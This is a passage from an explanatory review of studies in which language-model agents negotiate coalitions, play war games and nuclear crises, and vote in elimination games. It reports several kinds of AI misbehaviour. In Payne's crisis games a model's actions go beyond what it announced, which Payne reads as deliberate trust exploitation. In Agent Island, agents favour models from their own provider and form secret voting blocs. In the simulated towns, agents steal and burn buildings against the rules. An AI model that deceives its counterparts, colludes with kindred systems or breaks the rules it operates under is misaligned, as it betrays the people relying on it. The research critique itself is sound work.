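| Simulated influence | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Seats | 50.0% | 27.1% | 22.9% |
| Power in the whole parliament | 55.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

All three simulated shares fall between an equal split and the seat shares. This is plausible for talks in which every partner has a veto but one is much larger. However, the scoring method also pushes the shares towards equality, because every party that contributed to a Synthesized clause gets a point. In the first run, if each Direct or Diluted clause earned points for only one party, Synthesized clauses supplied about 166 of the 867 points. That is 2.8 points per Synthesized clause, so all three parties must have received a point for nearly all of these clauses. About a fifth of the points were therefore divided almost equally, regardless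 of which party had the stronger position.

### When one model writes for everyone

Researchers can also study the formateur's task without party agents. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,225 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022. A model receives an issue and the positions of two, four or six party groups, which are randomly assigned seats, and writes a resolution. GPT-4o-mini then estimates what share of each group would vote for it.

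In one example, about falling milk prices, the Greens held 50% of the seats, the centre-right EPP and the left-wing GUE/NGL held 20% each, and the Eurosceptic EFD held 10%. The judge estimated that 50% of the Greens, 90% of the EPP, 70% of GUE/NGL and 30% of the EFD would support the model's draft. Weighted by seat share, total support was 60%, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds.

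Zhang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025. The best three, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, won a simple majority in 83% to 93% of cases and a two-thirds majority in 51% to 63%. The baseline was a rule that adopts the largest group's position. With six groups, the rule won a two-thirds majority in 28% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, so the better models do more than copy the largest group. But with two groups and only a simple majority required, the other three models did worse than the rule.

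Zhang and colleagues also report that models depend on dominant parties. The ratio of the largest group's contribution to that of the others was 0.91 to 0.95 in drafts that passed and 0.58 to 0.67 in drafts that failed. They conclude that the models can't unite the smaller groups. But some of this difference would appear even with a fair drafter, because a draft that the largest group supports starts with more votes. A better test would use only cases in which the smaller groups together have enough seats to pass a draft, and check how often a model finds a text that they would all support.

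Zhang and colleagues also found that, although the seats were random, each group's average support for the models' drafts resembled its support for real resolutions. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the drafts with the position of a randomly chosen group, so they attribute it to partisan bias in the models and not to the judge. But a party with moderate positions will be fairly happy with most compromises, whoever writes them. This could also explain why the untuned formateur in the Flemish talks favoured moderate parties. Researchers could test whether the parties' names make a difference by swapping the names and keeping the positions the same.

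*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models negotiation without parties. Each simulated participant has an ideal sentence of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming. A program converts the sentences into lists of numbers to measure how far apart they are in meaning. A mediator picks two groups, has GPT-3.5 write ten sentences that combine their positions, and offers them the sentence closest to the average of those positions, weighted by group size. In the simplest version, a participant accepts if the new sentence is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when a majority supports one text.

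Bringing a majority together took 4.8 rounds on average when the compromise was chosen from several drafts, compared with 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote only one draft each time and 41.8 when it wrote a random sentence. Even an old model could therefore write compromises that quickly won a majority.

The task was much easier than real coalition talks. The mediator knew every participant's ideal, while real parties hide how far they would go. Participants also didn't care who else supported the text, whereas that concern held up the Flemish talks. Distance between sentences is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. "Tax carbon now" and "Don't tax carbon now" may be close together because they are about the same thing, but hardly anyone would accept both.

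### Why predicting a vote isn't forming a coalition

Some studies test whether models can predict how politicians vote. Kreutner and colleagues compared their agents' votes with 27,770 real votes by 710 members of the European Parliament. The best version, using Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the most common vote gives 0.666. It also correctly predicted a group's majority position in 86.3% of cases, but almost never predicted an abstention.

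Much of this accuracy comes from knowing the politician's party. A smaller Llama model scored 0.722 given only a member's name and national party, and 0.728 when also given the member's age, gender, birthplace, country and European group.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses UN Security Council records to test how well models predict votes. Members voted in favour in 17,020 of 17,430 cases, so a model that always predicted "in favour" would be right about 98% of the time. The paper therefore reports balanced accuracy, which gives each type of vote equal weight, and GPT-4o scored 0.823. But only 16 votes were against, so a large part of that score depends on very few cases.

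Another of their tests is closer to forming an alliance. The model plays a country that has drafted a resolution and has to pick its co-sponsor from a list. GPT-4o chose correctly 72.6% of the time from two candidates and 46.4% from five, where guessing would give 50% and 20%. This shows some knowledge of which countries work together, but the model only has to recognise the country's actual co-sponsor, not persuade anyone to join.

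In coalition talks, parties can change both the text of a proposal and each other's votes. Suppose party A wants more social housing, party B wants lower property taxes, and neither can pass a law alone. Each gains 3 points from its own policy and loses 1 from the other's. If the two policies come to a vote separately, B votes against the housing and A votes against the tax cut, so both fail. A model that predicts these votes is right. But if the parties agree to pass both policies, each gains 2 points overall. The same predictions would then be wrong, because each party now has a reason to vote for a policy it dislikes.

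Kreutner and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out this strategic side of coalitions. They suggest this may be one reason it misses abstentions, since groups that need to hold a majority together risk losing it if they abstain, a risk opposition groups don't face.

Clause tracing would also miss much of this deal. The housing and tax policies would both survive unchanged, so each would count as Direct and earn its party 3 points, and the scores would not show that either party had given anything up. To detect the trade, researchers would also have to record what each party had opposed at the start and later accepted.

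## How do agents playing states treat their allies?

A party that breaks a coalition agreement may bring down its own government. States share no such government, so an agent playing a state has to judge for itself whether a neighbour will attack and whether an ally will help. The studies in this area are recent and show more about threats than about loyalty.

### A war game with three variations

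A **security dilemma** arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Two states that would both prefer peace can then go to war because each fears the other will strike first.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the treatment of allies to a choice between attacking and doing nothing. A state does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while the other attacks. All agents choose at the same time, and the game ends after the first round in which anyone attacks. The program stops after ten rounds, but the instructions describe the number of rounds only as unknown.

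Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, adding a third state, telling the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them post public messages. Four models each played 20 games of every version, 320 in total.

| Games that ended in war | Two states | Three states | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
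| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In any single round, attacking brings a better result whatever the other state does, so these rates may reflect greed as well as fear.

Wars increase with three states partly because one more state might attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the two-state game, the share of wars would have risen from 65% to about 71%. But the agents also became more aggressive: 62% of them attacked, compared with 49% in the two-state game. The third state couldn't become anyone's ally because the agents couldn't talk and an attack had no particular target. Chupilkin leaves alliances to future work.

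Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars with messages to agents being able to signal their intentions and reward each other's restraint. The timing of the wars is evidence against this. Agents could read a message only in the round after it was written, so none had read any when making the first choice. War broke out in the first round in 51 of the 80 games without messages and 33 of the 80 games with them, and only one war broke out later in each version. Agents in the games with messages may have been more willing to wait because they knew they would be able to talk, or the mention of public messages may have made the game seem friendlier. Researchers could separate these explanations from the effect of the messages themselves by letting agents talk before the first choice.

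Some agents made promises in their messages. One GPT-5 agent pledged never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". There were too few wars after the first round to tell whether agents would keep such pledges when seriously tempted to break them.

### Why a known last round undermines peace

Suppose a game between two states lasts exactly three rounds, unless an attack ends it early. Each peaceful round gives both states 3 points. A state that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 5 points and the neighbour gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1.

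Round 3 is the last, so the states have no future cooperation to protect. Attacking earns a state 5 points instead of 3 if the other does nothing, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack and get 1 point each.

In round 2, both states can foresee this. If they keep the peace, each will get 3 points now and 1 in the last round. A state that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 5 now instead of 3, and one that expects to be attacked also does better by attacking, so both attack in round 2.

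The same calculation applies in round 1, where waiting is worth 3 + 1 = 4 points and attacking is worth 5. The two states go to war immediately and each get 1 point, although three peaceful rounds would have given them 9. Working out the last decision first, and then each earlier one in light of it, is called **backward induction**.

All 80 games with a known last round ended in war, 60 of them in the first round. Even Claude Sonnet, which had kept the peace in every ordinary two-state game, went to war in all 20 of its games here. A Gemini agent wrote that it would use backward induction and reasoned back from round 10 to round 1, though it may have been repeating a textbook argument.

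However, Chupilkin's instructions only rank the four outcomes, and the argument depends on how much each is worth. If attacking a peaceful state brought 3.5 points in our example instead of 5, each state would do better to wait until round 3, as long as the other did too. War would still be certain, but only at the end. Only one of the 80 games stayed peaceful until the tenth round, so the agents mostly attacked sooner, even though waiting would also have been consistent with the instructions.

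### A threat from inside the alliance

In the Greenland simulation by Adl and Williams, the state making the threats is an ally. Six agents, including those playing NATO, Canada and Russia, choose their actions at the same time in each of five rounds. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3, and each played every role in some of the games. Adl and Williams report 3,604 completed games with prompts in English, Danish or Chinese.

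Many of these games probably involved no language model. Adl and Williams found that their archive mixes real games with test runs, where a stand-in program returned answers within about two milliseconds. Of the 3,615 files, which include 11 repeated games, 2,185 look real, 1,160 look like test runs and 270 are unclear. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real.

Adl and Williams treat four comparisons in the English games as confirmatory: coercion framing, legal framing, Russia's role and the models' countries of origin. They treat comparisons between languages as exploratory. The English sample's 77,137 actions come from all 2,572 English games, about 15% of which are test runs or unclear. Calls to a model failed in 524 games, and the program recorded each failure as a cooperative offer, which makes the agents look more cooperative than they were.

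### How many allies does it take?

Adl and Williams use an enforcement game to explain the problem facing the other allies. Each may want to stop the strongest member from coercing a weaker one, but would lose a lot by opposing it alone.

Suppose ten allies could oppose the coercer. Each ally that does gains 3 points for upholding the alliance's rules and 1 for helping the victim, but loses an equal share of a total of 12 points. Each ally that stays out gains 2 points for avoiding a confrontation, but loses 0.2 in reputation for every ally that opposes the coercer.

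| Other allies opposing | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

An ally should oppose the coercer only if it expects at least four others to do the same. If five of the ten allies oppose it, each has four partners and wants to stay, and the other five gain by joining. If only four oppose it, each has three partners and does better by leaving, so the opposition collapses. Full opposition and no opposition are both stable, so the outcome depends on what the allies expect of each other.

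If the total cost doubles to 24, perhaps because the allies depend on the coercer for their own defence, the tipping point rises from four other allies to seven. An ally that commits early leaves fewer others to persuade. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's decision to spend 42 billion kroner on Arctic defence as this kind of commitment. Their simplified formula for the tipping point can be far off. In our first example, it gives about eight other allies instead of four.

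The simulation can't show whether there is a tipping point or where it lies. A single agent plays the whole of NATO, so its members can't wait for one another, and none of the eight available actions lets an agent join others in opposing the United States. Adl and Williams find that games with an early military threat tend to become more hostile, while games that begin with offers tend to stay cooperative. This pattern is consistent with a tipping point, but it would also appear if some groups of models were more aggressive throughout.

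### What changed the agents' behaviour

Adl and Williams count four actions as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. The table gives their share of all actions in the English games.

| Version of the game | Escalatory actions |
|---|---|
| Neutral framing | 10.7% |
| Coercion framing | 28.6% |
| Legal framing | 10.9% |
| Russia in its ordinary role (all framings) | 22.2% |
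| Russia as a spoiler (all framings) | 16.1% |

The coercion framing presents a US takeover of Greenland as a real possibility. It had the clearest effect in the study, raising all eight models' scores on an index that combines escalation, broken commitments and norm violations. The increases ranged from 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.183 for Kimi K2.6.

We can't tell from the result how the agents treated their allies, because the figures combine all six roles. The United States threatening Denmark with tariffs counts as escalation, but so does Canada threatening the United States with tariffs to defend Denmark. The increase could reflect more coercion, more resistance to it, or both. Adl and Williams could learn much more by counting who did what to whom, especially how often Canada and NATO acted against the United States on Denmark's behalf.

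The legal framing emphasises international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Adl and Williams conclude that it can offset the effect of the coercion framing, but the 10.9% escalation rate comes from games that used the legal framing instead of the coercion framing, and it is no lower than the rate with neutral framing. The study's mixed version, which apparently combines the legal and coercion framings, is a better test. If the English games were split evenly between the two versions of Russia's role, the published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the actions in the mixed version were escalatory. The legal framing would then have offset only a small part of the coercion framing's effect.

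Adl and Williams expected Russia to cause more escalation when its instructions made it a spoiler, an actor that benefits from dividing the others, but escalation fell. They suggest that a visible spoiler encourages the others to show restraint, and they count the result as support for the enforcement game's mechanism but not for its predicted direction. This is generous to the theory, because if either more or less escalation would have supported the mechanism, the comparison was not a real test of it.

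The three Chinese models escalated more on average than the five Western ones, but the difference was modest and the models didn't divide neatly by country. The coercion framing affected Mistral Large 3, a French model, more than China's DeepSeek V3.2. With only three Chinese models, it is hard to tell a difference between countries from differences between individual companies.

### Did anyone acquire Greenland peacefully?

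Adl and Williams found what they call a peaceful US acquisition in 58 (1.9%) of the 3,080 games without failed model calls. A game qualified if the United States took none of the four escalatory actions against Denmark, Greenland or the whole group, and Denmark or Greenland conceded something or transferred enough value to the United States. Greenland didn't have to change hands. In one of these games, the United States offered to extend the lease on its existing base and share revenue, and Denmark conceded in the third round.

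Only DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 achieved this outcome when playing the United States. In 49 of the 58 games, the United States dealt only with Denmark and never addressed Greenland. Adl and Williams conclude that the choice of model can determine whether an adviser identifies a peaceful option.

Very little evidence supports that conclusion, because 49 of the 58 cases come from the Danish and Chinese games. Only nine of the 2,037 English games (about 0.4%) qualify, and some of those may also be test runs. In 32 games, the moves attributed to DeepSeek are the same five actions in the same order. A model might repeat a plan it favours, but a stand-in program with fixed answers would also produce this repetition.

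### Inferring what an agent values

Adl and Williams also try to work out the preferences behind the models' choices. They give each action a utility, a number that represents how attractive it is to the agent:

utility = α × own gain + β × kindness × other's gain − γ × gap between the gains − δ × norm violation − η × broken commitment

"Kindness" is +1 if the other side's last action was cooperative, −1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was neutral. The researchers set the gains and decide which actions violate a norm. The five Greek letters are unknown weights, such as α for self-interest and δ for respect for norms. The researchers assume the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility, then find the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

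Suppose an agent choosing between two actions appeals to an institution 73% of the time and makes a military threat 27% of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so the appeal's utility must be higher by ln 2.7, or about 1. If the threat would bring the agent 0.2 more but violate a norm, and the actions are otherwise equal, then δ − 0.2α = 1, where α is the weight on the agent's gain and δ is the penalty for violating the norm. Both α = 1 with δ = 1.2 and α = 5 with δ = 2 fit this equation. Researchers need choices among more actions to tell the two apart, and the study has eight actions.

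This method can't show that an agent is pursuing anything, because it assumes that the agent is. An agent might appeal to institutions when it plays Denmark simply because Danish diplomats do so in its training text. The method would still produce weights, probably with a high δ, even if the agent had never compared outcomes. It would also produce weights for the stand-in program, whose answers are part of the English data.

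The weights are also imprecise. When Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial agents with known weights, the average errors were between 56% and 106% of each weight's range, so they rely on the signs of the weights and the order of the models. But some signs changed when they removed the games with failed calls.

The estimated weights also fail a simple check. According to the theory, cooperation is likely if 3β + 4γ is greater than α. All eight models meet this condition. Kimi K2.6 meets it by the widest margin, yet it escalated more than any other model. Adl and Williams respond that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The weights would be more convincing if estimates from one set of games could predict the same model's choices in another set with different payoffs.

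### Signals and commitments in Payne's nuclear crises

Researchers have had language models play states since at least 2023, when the WarAgent project began simulating past conflicts, including both world wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes how, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had ready-made models play nations in simulated crises and scored how far the models escalated.

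Payne, at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games between two nuclear powers. The models chose what to announce and what to do from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's actions were close to its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level moves. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

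The rules make that harder to establish. Each side sees the other's announcement only on the next turn, along with the move itself, so a false announcement can't mislead an opponent about that move and can only affect how much the opponent trusts later announcements.

Accidents also complicate the count of moves that went beyond what a model announced. When a model chooses a nuclear-level move, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through, although the model had chosen what it announced. The record for that turn lists the action after the accident. If the other figures use the same record, some moves that seem to go beyond an announcement may also have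 been accidents.

Conditional threats are closer to commitments, because the opponent can read them before deciding whether to meet the condition. Payne counted 285 such threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34, and opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate after each model's threats. We can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when no threat was made.

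In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted much more aggressively, and its opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 67% of the time, compared with 43% in games without one. This resembles the effect of a known last round in Chupilkin's experiment, but Payne's evidence is weaker because the games with deadlines also involved different crises, including threats to the government's survival. Chupilkin changed only what the agents knew about the game's length.

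The simulations provide very little evidence about how agents treat allies. In one scenario, three allied nations are watching the dispute, and the text includes a warning that weakness will set off a "cascade of defections". Payne compares three games of this scenario. The game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, while the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude stopped at a lower level of nuclear conflict. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Behaviour varied widely under the same warning, but the comparison includes only one game per pairing, so some of the difference may be chance.

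Payne also reports that models spontaneously reasoned about credibility, but the instructions in this scenario already describe backing down as a threat to the leader's credibility with its allies, so the models had little need to think of it themselves. No agent plays those allies, so they can't defect or be abandoned. In the game between the two copies of GPT-5.2, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns without any cascade of defections.

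## Do agents side with models of their own kind?

Two copies of GPT-5.2 opposed each other for 40 turns in one of Payne's crises, so sharing a model doesn't stop agents from competing. But if a party's agent goes easier on agents from its own provider (the company that trained the model), the party may lose out even though nobody intended it. *Agent Island*, the elimination game modelled on *Survivor*, is the largest test of this preference so far.

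### The final vote in Agent Island

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. Each game has seven different models, and several can come from the same provider. They play under random names such as "PXBB", so they don't know which models they are facing. After five rounds of private talks, speeches and votes, the five eliminated players act as a jury and choose the winner from the last two.

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, while an average player would win about one in seven. Murphy gives each model a skill score and assumes that its chance of winning a game is its score divided by the total for all seven players. The highest scores are 5.64 for GPT-5.5 and 3.10 for GPT-5.2. Murphy points out that these scores would be less reliable if a player's chances also depended on how many of its provider's models were on the jury.

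To test for this, Murphy took the games in which the two finalists came from different providers and paired every juror with each finalist, which gave 3,601 observations. OpenAI's models were popular with everyone and often sat on the jury, so OpenAI jurors would often have voted for OpenAI finalists without any loyalty. The regression therefore estimates how likely each provider's finalists are to win a vote from another provider's juror (61% for OpenAI and 41% for Google, for example), and then how much more support they get from jurors of the same provider. The increase is 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), so a Google finalist would have a 49% chance of winning a Google juror's vote.

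In an otherwise even final, one such juror would raise a finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, and five would raise it to about 65%.

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from its own provider's jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |
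| All others | 3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI, but only OpenAI's effect is statistically significant. The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's effects is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

The method may exaggerate some of these figures. When an Anthropic model faces an OpenAI model in the final, the "outsiders" judging the Anthropic model include OpenAI jurors. If those jurors favour the OpenAI finalist, Anthropic's jurors will look loyal by comparison even if they are neutral. The regression also uses one baseline for all of a provider's models, although OpenAI's models range from GPT-5.5 to o4-mini, which scores 0.15. Murphy could avoid both problems by comparing jurors within the same game, who all judge the same two finalists, and treating jurors from the rival finalist's provider separately.

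### Three possible causes

The names were random, so something else must explain the preference. A juror might recognise the writing style of models from its own provider, or find that style easier to follow. Similar training might also lead these models to favour the same arguments and value the same qualities in a player. Or jurors might be rewarding earlier allies, if models from the same provider made more pacts with each other or voted against each other less often.

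The game log that Murphy prints shows how hard it is to tell an alliance from the similar behaviour of related models. In the third round, the players PXBB and XTFR both criticised "disclosure-policing" in their speeches. A third player, QSZX, took the shared phrase as evidence of a secret bloc, and PXBB, XTFR and one other player promptly voted QSZX out. PXBB and XTFR later reached the final. Two related models might choose the same phrase independently, but PXBB also said in its speech that the two had agreed on a common "trigger" for their votes, so an alliance is the most likely explanation in this case.

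Murphy doesn't test the causes, but researchers could replay the final votes from the published logs with one thing changed.

| Change to the final vote | Recognised style | Shared taste in arguments | Earlier alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites every message in one uniform style | Preference disappears | Preference remains | Preference remains |
| New jurors, who never played, read only the final speeches | Preference remains | Preference remains | Preference disappears |

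If the preference persisted after both changes, shared taste would be the most likely cause. The causes may also be linked, since a familiar style could be why two players made a pact. The existing logs could also help, because the first player to choose a partner for a private talk has read nothing by the others and so can favour its own provider's models only by luck. If same-provider pairs become more common in later rounds, something in the messages must be drawing the players together.

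### False labels work as well as true ones

In other experiments, researchers tell agents which group everyone belongs to. Del Giudice and colleagues ran 9 to 25 agents on up to five small open-weight models: Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3, Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they removed players one at a time by a two-thirds majority. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. All the agents succeeded or failed together.

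Del Giudice and colleagues then grouped the agents by who adopted whose votes, and compared these groups with the model families. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They ran each version 50 times, and the table shows the range of average scores across group sizes.

| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing players |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
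| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False labels, compared with those labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False labels, compared with the true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents mostly took sides according to the labels, even when the labels were false. They also split into factions over meaningless colour labels such as "teal" and "coral", and the factions disappeared when the labels were hidden. Labelled groups needed about 30% more rounds to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

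Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each message was to each model, and found models predicted messages from their own family slightly better. This was true with or without labels, but without labels it had little effect on whose votes the agents adopted. This is some evidence against recognised style as the reason agents sided with their own kind in Agent Island, but it is fairly weak because the models were small and had few arguments to judge. A stronger model reading a long speech might behave differently.

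It isn't clear that the agents preferred their own family, either. They had to agree on a name and had no good reason to choose one over another, so a shared label gave them something to coordinate on. If the Qwen agents all back a Qwen agent and the Gemma agents all back a Gemma agent, the group will split even though everyone is trying to agree. Researchers could test this by giving the agents another obvious choice, such as an agent marked as the default leader. If the factions then disappeared, the agents would have been using the labels mainly to coordinate.

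### Whose wrong answers do agents accept?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with correct answers, so agents didn't need a label to coordinate. The models saw questions from nine tasks, along with the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials.

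| Groups | All peers from the model's own group | All peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |

The models mainly discounted the other group and trusted their own only slightly more than unlabelled peers. The meaningless colours had a larger effect than real differences between model families. The result for a model's own family becomes significant when Llama 3.2 3B is excluded, a very small model that followed unlabelled peers 40.8% of the time.

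Soffer and colleagues also added an eighth peer who gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, one such ally reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference to the models. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, the models accepted the wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of trials. An outside agent that contradicts a coalition may therefore strengthen it, even if the agent is right.

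Asking the models to reason step by step reduced conformity to unlabelled peers to 6.7%. The rate was 8.1% with a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% with one from the other group, and neither difference was significant. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the effect of identity, but part of the reduction occurred because the models conformed less to everyone. Relative to unlabelled peers, a majority from the model's own group still raised conformity by about 20%, compared with 26% without reasoning, while one from the other group lowered it by about 17%, compared with 42%. Reasoning may also suppress the effect less in politics, because a model can work out the answer to a science question for itself, but a juror in Agent Island has no correct answer to find.

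In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similar personalities instead of shared group names. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B each played a character and heard from two peers, one similar to that character and one different. When both peers gave wrong answers, the models adopted the similar peer's answer more often. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the gap between the two adoption rates was at most about 4 percentage points when the peers were almost equally similar to the character. When the peers differed most in similarity, the gap was 21 points for GPT-4o, 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Qwen3-8B.

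The models also made poor use of correct answers from the different peer. When the two peers differed most, GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly if both peers were wrong, 58% if only the different peer was right, and 87% if only the similar peer was right. Hiding the peers' descriptions brought the bias close to zero. Of three remedies that kept the descriptions, telling GPT-4o to ignore similarity worked best.

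Some of this preference may be reasonable. In the example that Lei and colleagues print, the model plays a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist, and the different one is an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. The data scientist is more likely to know the answer to a technical question. Lei and colleagues could check whether models playing artists also trust other artists on technical questions. If those models did, similarity would explain the preference better than expertise.

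### Are models repeating a famous experiment?

In a **minimal group experiment**, psychologists divide people into groups for a trivial reason and check whether they favour their own. As Soffer and colleagues recount, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed in 1971 that people do so even when the groups reflect only a preference for one abstract painter over another. The members had no shared history or beliefs and didn't interact. In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues added group membership to Asch's conformity test. People accepted an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group, 8% when it came from the other group, and 32% when nobody mentioned groups.

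Language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of these experiments. A model assigned to "Group Blue" might favour Blue because that text describes people doing so. Its behaviour would then reveal little about how it chooses allies elsewhere.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question, from about 4,400 small simulated societies running on 15 OpenAI and three Claude models. A society usually had eight agents, all running on the same model, split into two groups with arbitrary names. After ten rounds of sharing points, each agent divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

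Chen measures favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group. In the standard version of the task, where agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, twelve of the OpenAI models showed substantial favouritism from the label alone, with a median of about 6 points. When Chen let agents keep points, the median fell to about 2.

The effect was therefore largest in the version closest to the classic experiment, as we would expect if the models were copying it. But the effect could also arise because an agent has to give points away and only the label distinguishes the two recipients. Knowing about the experiment also isn't enough to produce the effect. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly, although their training text probably described the experiment too.

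When agents could keep points, their experience in the earlier rounds mattered more than the label. It added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced this experience with invented records. If the records showed each group favouring itself, every OpenAI model except the smallest favoured its own group by at least 5.6 points. If they showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was at most 1.6 points. If they showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models also favoured the other group, by 0.8 to 9.0 points.

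Chen argues that a model reciting the human result would not turn against its own group. This argument is convincing for the effect of experience, but it doesn't rule out recitation when agents see only a label. Models may also copy the pattern in a record because they were trained to predict text. Opus 5.5 copied selectively, though. It imitated favouritism towards the other group but showed little towards its own, even when the records contained it. The results with allies are further evidence against simple copying, because the models did not reproduce Asch's finding, which is also famous.

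In another version, the agent's fellow group member had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. The 11 more capable OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. When Chen hid the group labels and gave both recipients new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents that still favour their group when only the labels are hidden may therefore just be recognising individuals, although earlier work described this as a group bias that standard audits miss.

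This makes earlier alliances a more plausible cause of the voting pattern in Agent Island, where players keep the same name throughout a game and jurors can remember who treated them well. But all the agents in each of Chen's societies ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether real differences between models would matter too.

### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared single-model groups with a mixed-model group over a much longer period. Their company, Emergence AI, placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could steal, fight and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited this. At the town hall, they could propose new laws, adding new residents or removing existing ones, and a proposal needed 70% of the votes to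 pass.

In four of the towns, all the agents ran on the same model. The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Each agent's instructions named its own model but not the models of the other agents.

| Town | Survivors | Voting | New articles in the constitution | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 0 |
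| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | Few proposals, mostly in favour | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | Proposals but no votes | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | Most votes of all, about 55% in favour | 15 | 237 or 352 |

The company ran each town several times but took its figures from a single run of each, which it considered representative. It reports that the overall pattern was consistent across runs, but not how much the numbers varied. Of the two crime totals for the mixed town, 237 comes from the paper and 352 from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*. We should therefore treat the table as five case studies.

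The agents in the Claude town voted together as often as a very united coalition would, though copies of one model can agree this often without any pact. They cast at most eight votes against proposals in the whole run, so they can't have rejected more than eight.

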